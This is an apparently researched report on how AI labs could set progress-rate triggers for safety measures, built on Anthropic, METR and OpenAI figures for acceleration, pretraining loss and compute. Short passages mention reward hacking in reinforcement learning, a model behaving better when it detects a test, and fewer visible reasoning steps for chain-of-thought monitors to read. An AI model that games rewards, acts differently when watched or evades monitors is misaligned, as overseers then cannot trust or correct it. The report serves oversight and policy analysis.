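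Anthropic's own analysis had a similar problem. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, gives the acceleration as 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold because it attributed the faster progress to human research. The fivefold rule applies regardless of cause. Anterola and colleagues defend this by arguing that any faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other risk.

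### Waiting to release

A company can lower its measured pace by releasing a model later. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 60 days later, the 16-point gain would have been spread over 194 days, and the multiple would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.84. The company's researchers could still have used the model during the delay.

Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to date a model from when it becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits because companies don't always publish that date. A constant delay before release doesn't affect the measured speed, since it moves both dates equally, but a delay that grows just as capability leaps can hide the speedup. The delay could also grow for good reasons. A company that starts holding each new model for 60 to 90 days as a safety measure would look slower at the first release under the new policy, even though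 it might have just sped up. Dating models from the end of training would avoid this.

### False alarms and late alarms

Even a company whose pace never changes will sometimes seem to have sped up. The example company makes four jumps a year that average 3.5 points each, or 14 points a year, so it gains an average of 3.5 points every three months. A rule that triggers when the pace doubles would fire if the company gained 7 points in three months, which could happen with two average jumps or one large one.

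The rule fires when *N* is greater than *M*, and the probability comes from the same two Poisson counts as before. For a doubling over three months, *N* averages 1 and *M* averages 2, so the probability is 18%.

The table below also gives the false alarms for a company whose research advances steadily but whose releases still come at random times, each revealing the progress made since the last. The last three columns show how long each rule takes to fire if smooth progress suddenly speeds up.

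| Rule | False alarms per window, independent jumps | False alarms per window, steady research | Delay if pace doubles | Delay if pace triples | Delay if pace rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice baseline over 3 months | 18% | 16% | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Twice baseline over 6 months | 15% | 7% | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Twice baseline over 12 months | 9% | 1% | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
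| Five times baseline over 3 months | 2% | 1% | never | never | 3 months |

A company that checked the three-month doubling rule every quarter would have at least one false alarm in 55% of years, compared with 9% for the fivefold rule.

Steady research can still produce false alarms, because a model released after a long wait can bring six months of research into a three-month window. If the rule measures from one release to another, as Anterola and colleagues do, it never fires by mistake when research is steady, because the gain between two models is always proportional to the time between them. If jumps are independent, the release-to-release version of the fivefold rule, with the shortcut, fires by mistake at about one release in 66, or roughly once every 16 years.

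The delays come from averaging old progress with new. If the pace rises to *f* times baseline, a rule that requires *q* times baseline over a window of length *W* fires after

delay = *W*(*q* − 1)/(*f* − 1),

provided that *f* is at least *q*. With a 12-month window and a tripled pace, the example company gains 21 points before the alarm. With a three-month window it gains about 5.

By this formula, a 12-month doubling rule detects a fivefold pace after three months, as the fivefold rule does. It also detects a pace of two, three or four times baseline, which the fivefold rule never would. But to detect a fivefold pace that quickly, the company has to check the 12-month rule every few months, and each extra check adds to the 9% chance of a false alarm.

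Detection is less reliable when progress comes in jumps than when it is smooth. Suppose the example company doubles its pace by making eight jumps a year, and the whole window comes after the change. The doubling rule fires in only 40% of three-month windows and 45% of 12-month ones, because the bar is exactly at the new average and totals fall below the average slightly more often than above it. With a 12-month window, lowering the bar to 1.5 times baseline would catch the doubling 66% of the time but raise the false alarm rate from 9% to 21%.

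These figures all assume the company knows its baseline. In any one year, the example company has a 27% chance of gaining 7 points or less, half its usual 14. If it took its baseline from a year with a 7-point gain, false alarms would rise from 2% to 13% for the fivefold rule and from 9% to 43% for the 12-month doubling rule. A longer window doesn't correct this error, because every window is compared with the same wrong baseline. Measuring the baseline over a longer period helps, as long as the pace didn't change during that period.

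Comparing the current pace with the fastest earlier pace, as Anthropic now does, causes the opposite error of missing a real acceleration. Over six years with no acceleration and independent jumps, the example company's best year would bring about 28 points on average, twice its true pace, through luck alone. A trigger set at double that best year would require 56 points in a year, or four times the true pace. Anthropic's reference to "extended" progress guards against this only if the period is long enough for luck to even out.

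### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration due to AI below a factor of 2 for its models of 15 July. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

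METR had access to the private version and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, though nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

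METR's wider assessment of Anthropic, published the same day, estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With this much uncertainty, a trigger set at 2 would have fired if it required only that the company couldn't rule out 2, but not if it required the central estimate to reach 2.

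METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, it was easier to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump, so an outsider applying a rate trigger to released models would have had weaker evidence of acceleration than the company had.

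Finding the cause of the acceleration was harder still. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than 11 weeks and drew on about 15 interviews and a large amount of internal data. Outsiders can't check the result because of Anthropic's redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public has had to rely mainly on AI companies for details of the technology and its risks.

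In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it, based on METR's public findings and Anthropic's July wording. On 10 November Anthropic filed an amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. According to the filing as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

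The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. According to Zinner, the company wrote there that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are confusing to read together but compatible, because the card was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading. Pace is measured across a series of models, so an assessment of any single model can't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic had also assessed Claude Opus 5 on its own, partly on the basis that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Replacing researchers is a separate way to meet the same threshold, and it makes sense to assess a single model for that.

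Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast, because by the time a new model's score reveals a faster trend, the research behind that model is months old. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers must work is another reason why capability scores are a late signal. If computing power still grows threefold, methods would have to improve three times as fast to contribute the remaining 27-fold of the 81-fold growth in Anthropic's example. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their own work and doesn't grow any faster, they must work four to nine times as fast to improve methods two to three times as fast. Cotra guesses that the current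 speed-up is about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research accelerates. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

On those figures, researchers' speed rises a lot well before the pace of progress doubles, so a company could use that rise as an early warning. It would be a poor trigger by itself, because staff may misjudge their own speed and the conversion to overall progress depends on rough assumptions.

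Nobody outside the company can check a forecast-based trigger. According to Zinner, Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic could fix this without revealing its methods by publishing a forecast that others can score later. With the 16.4-point baseline that Anterola and colleagues used, a doubled pace would mean a gain of about 33 points on Anthropic's index over the next 12 months. If Anthropic published its probability for that gain and listed the benchmarks in the index, readers could judge a year later whether the trigger had fired too early.

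The consequences of a rate trigger should depend on how strong the evidence is. A company could start an outside review when it can't rule out a doubling, since a false alarm would take up only some staff time, and save more burdensome measures for when data from a 12-month window or several kinds of evidence point to a doubling. Anthropic's plans for when it meets its threshold include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

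## Would training loss or compute make a steadier trigger?

The public frontier jumps because companies release finished models one at a time. A trigger might therefore work better if it were based on something a lab can measure before a model is finished. Two candidates are pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and compute, the number of calculations that training takes.

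### What loss measures

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To measure loss, a lab takes text that it kept out of training and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

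and perplexity is e^loss, so loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. It is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Training loss includes partial credit for every token, so all-or-nothing scoring can't make it jump. It also passes through intermediate values as it falls, so a lab that has agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 can stop very close to it, whereas a new model can overshoot a capability threshold by several points. The lab has to allow for loss dropping faster at the end of the run, when labs usually lower the learning rate.

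### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and now calculates it on its own unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

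Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Kanchwala describes the eventual aim as a series of limits, each with its own condition.

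OpenAI also published the loss at which various abilities appeared. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Its models began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

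The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That uncertainty is a good reason to track loss, because a capability test finds only what its designers thought to look for, but it also makes it hard to choose a limit. A lab can know exactly when a model will reach a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether the model will be dangerous.

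### How long a limit would last

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If labs had agreed that February on a limit meant to last two years, they would have based it on the old trend and set it 0.044 below the best model of the time. At the new pace, OpenAI would have reached it in less than three and a half months.

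The same problem affects any limit set now. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. Reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the new pace, but almost a year and a half at the old one.

The new pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the time of the break in much the same way. If so, progress was unusually slow before the break and has been unusually fast since. The average pace since GPT-3.5 is roughly 0.06 a year, and at that rate 0.70 would be about half a year away.

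Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. The loss of its released models fell by 0.063 in the three years to April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November, the loss of its best unreleased model was another 0.025 lower. That is a pace of about 0.04 a year, still far from a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

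Measurement may also partly explain the shape of OpenAI's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small. But even if every figure is right, one company fixing one problem could cause a limit to be reached years earlier than expected. Loss falls gradually within a training run, but it can jump from one run to the next.

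### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

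| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

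The second drawback is that a lab could raise its measured loss with almost no harm to its business. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists several ways. A lab could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train partly towards a different goal, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, to lower its capability score, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

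Kaplan's contrast holds for models on sale. A company that uses a model only for its own research could test it half-heartedly and report a low score without losing customers. Such models are the most likely to speed up AI development, so a limit based on capability needs outside checks too.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. Labs could also move ordinary text prediction into a later training stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

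His evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. An automated audit gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19. The scores fell as the models got larger, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being in a test and might have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim. To do that, Anthropic would have to compare a large model given light reinforcement learning with a small one given enough to make it equally capable.

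However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this risk but replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and he still thinks limiting only pretraining is riskier.

### Two labs, two scales

A shared limit also needs a shared scale, which the labs don't have. Anthropic's loss figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best unreleased model. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company uses its own text and units, though the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared.

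*Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that even on the same text, a model's average loss per token depends on how it splits words into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total loss of 225. Another predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 200 longer tokens. Its average loss is 1.125, so it looks worse.

An outside evaluator could fix this by running the same test inside each company, using one secret collection of text. Ivanov ran a similar test in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured 19 downloadable reasoning models on text published after their training data ended, and adjusted for the differences in tokens. The main result was much the same whether he used web pages, computer code or a mixture of other text.

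Ivanov examined how much a loss limit would slow progress. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point pace of the best downloadable models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same share held for the leading companies, a 10-point gain would take 16 or 17 months under a limit, compared with less than nine months at 14 points a year.

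Halving the pace would be a large effect, but it depends on nobody finding a powerful new method for the later stages. All of Ivanov's models were reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the switch to reasoning. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months and gained 22 points on Anthropic's index with almost no change in loss, so a loss limit would not have slowed it.

A limit could also cause a jump in progress once it is lifted. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes in his summary of Kaplan's post that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Pachocki's series of limits would help if the next limit were already in place and close enough to stop the first new run.

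Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI; tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved. Evaluators working inside each company, with access like that of its staff, would check the results on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also supports his chief executive's idea of a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research.

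### Compute

A lab knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, because it has to set aside the chips. Compute can also be measured in the same unit, calculations, at every company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to decide which models count as frontier models.

Compute predicts loss well as long as the training method stays the same, but predicting what a model can do takes another step. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability.

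The bigger problem is that methods keep improving. In an example from Anthropic's safety framework, better methods alone triple effective compute each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about two years. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, which at the same rate would offset only about two years of improvement.

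The improvement can also come much faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading downloadable model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic then trained a larger model with ten times as much compute as its first, and it beat every public base model on perplexity. The first model took about half of GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, so even the larger one used only about a sixtieth of the compute set as the legal threshold.

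The same is true of some of the strongest models. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a company's total compute would cover those uses, but it would restrict the company's research and would not indicate how capable its next model would be.

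A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. A user who lets a model think for longer may get a better result without any more training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities accelerated in the same few months that companies let models use more compute per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. It can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

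Companies have tried to correct for better methods by using effective compute, for example to set test intervals in their early safety frameworks. But a lab has to estimate effective compute, and an estimate based on loss has the same weaknesses as loss.

### Comparing the measures

A lab can also run capability tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. Anthropic's 2026 scores show how much earlier these tests and loss figures can reveal progress than public releases do.

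| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In August, Anthropic already had a model with about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. By September it had one that scored higher than Fable 5.2. The scores of the unreleased models rose by 6.0 points between August and September and another 4.5 by November. Someone inside the company would have seen the jumps sooner, but those jumps were no smaller than typical jumps between released models.

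The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Early notice | Link to danger | Comparability between labs | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run starts | Weak, and weaker as methods improve | Good | Fairly easy with more efficient methods |
| Pretraining loss | During the run | Loose, with no information on later training | Poor without shared text | Easy and cheap |
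| Tests on internal checkpoints | Before release, often by months | Close, if the tests cover the danger | Good only if labs use the same tests and settings | Easy without outside evaluators, harder with them |
| Scores of released models | None | Close, but too late for dangers inside the lab | Fairly good | Easy, by delaying or withholding a release |

For a danger such as help with biological weapons, only the tests directly measure what a model can do. But they are less reliable early in training, because a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools may fail a task that its finished version would complete. Anthropic's index also isn't a neutral scale yet. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones.

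Loss can still help decide when to run the tests. Suppose a lab tests for dangerous abilities each time its best loss falls by 0.01. At OpenAI's old pace, it would test every five or six months, and at the new pace, about every three weeks. Testing would become more frequent as progress sped up, even if no one noticed the change. The lab would need a second rule for reinforcement learning, such as testing after every fixed amount of that training, because a model can gain 15 points from it while its pretraining loss stays the same.
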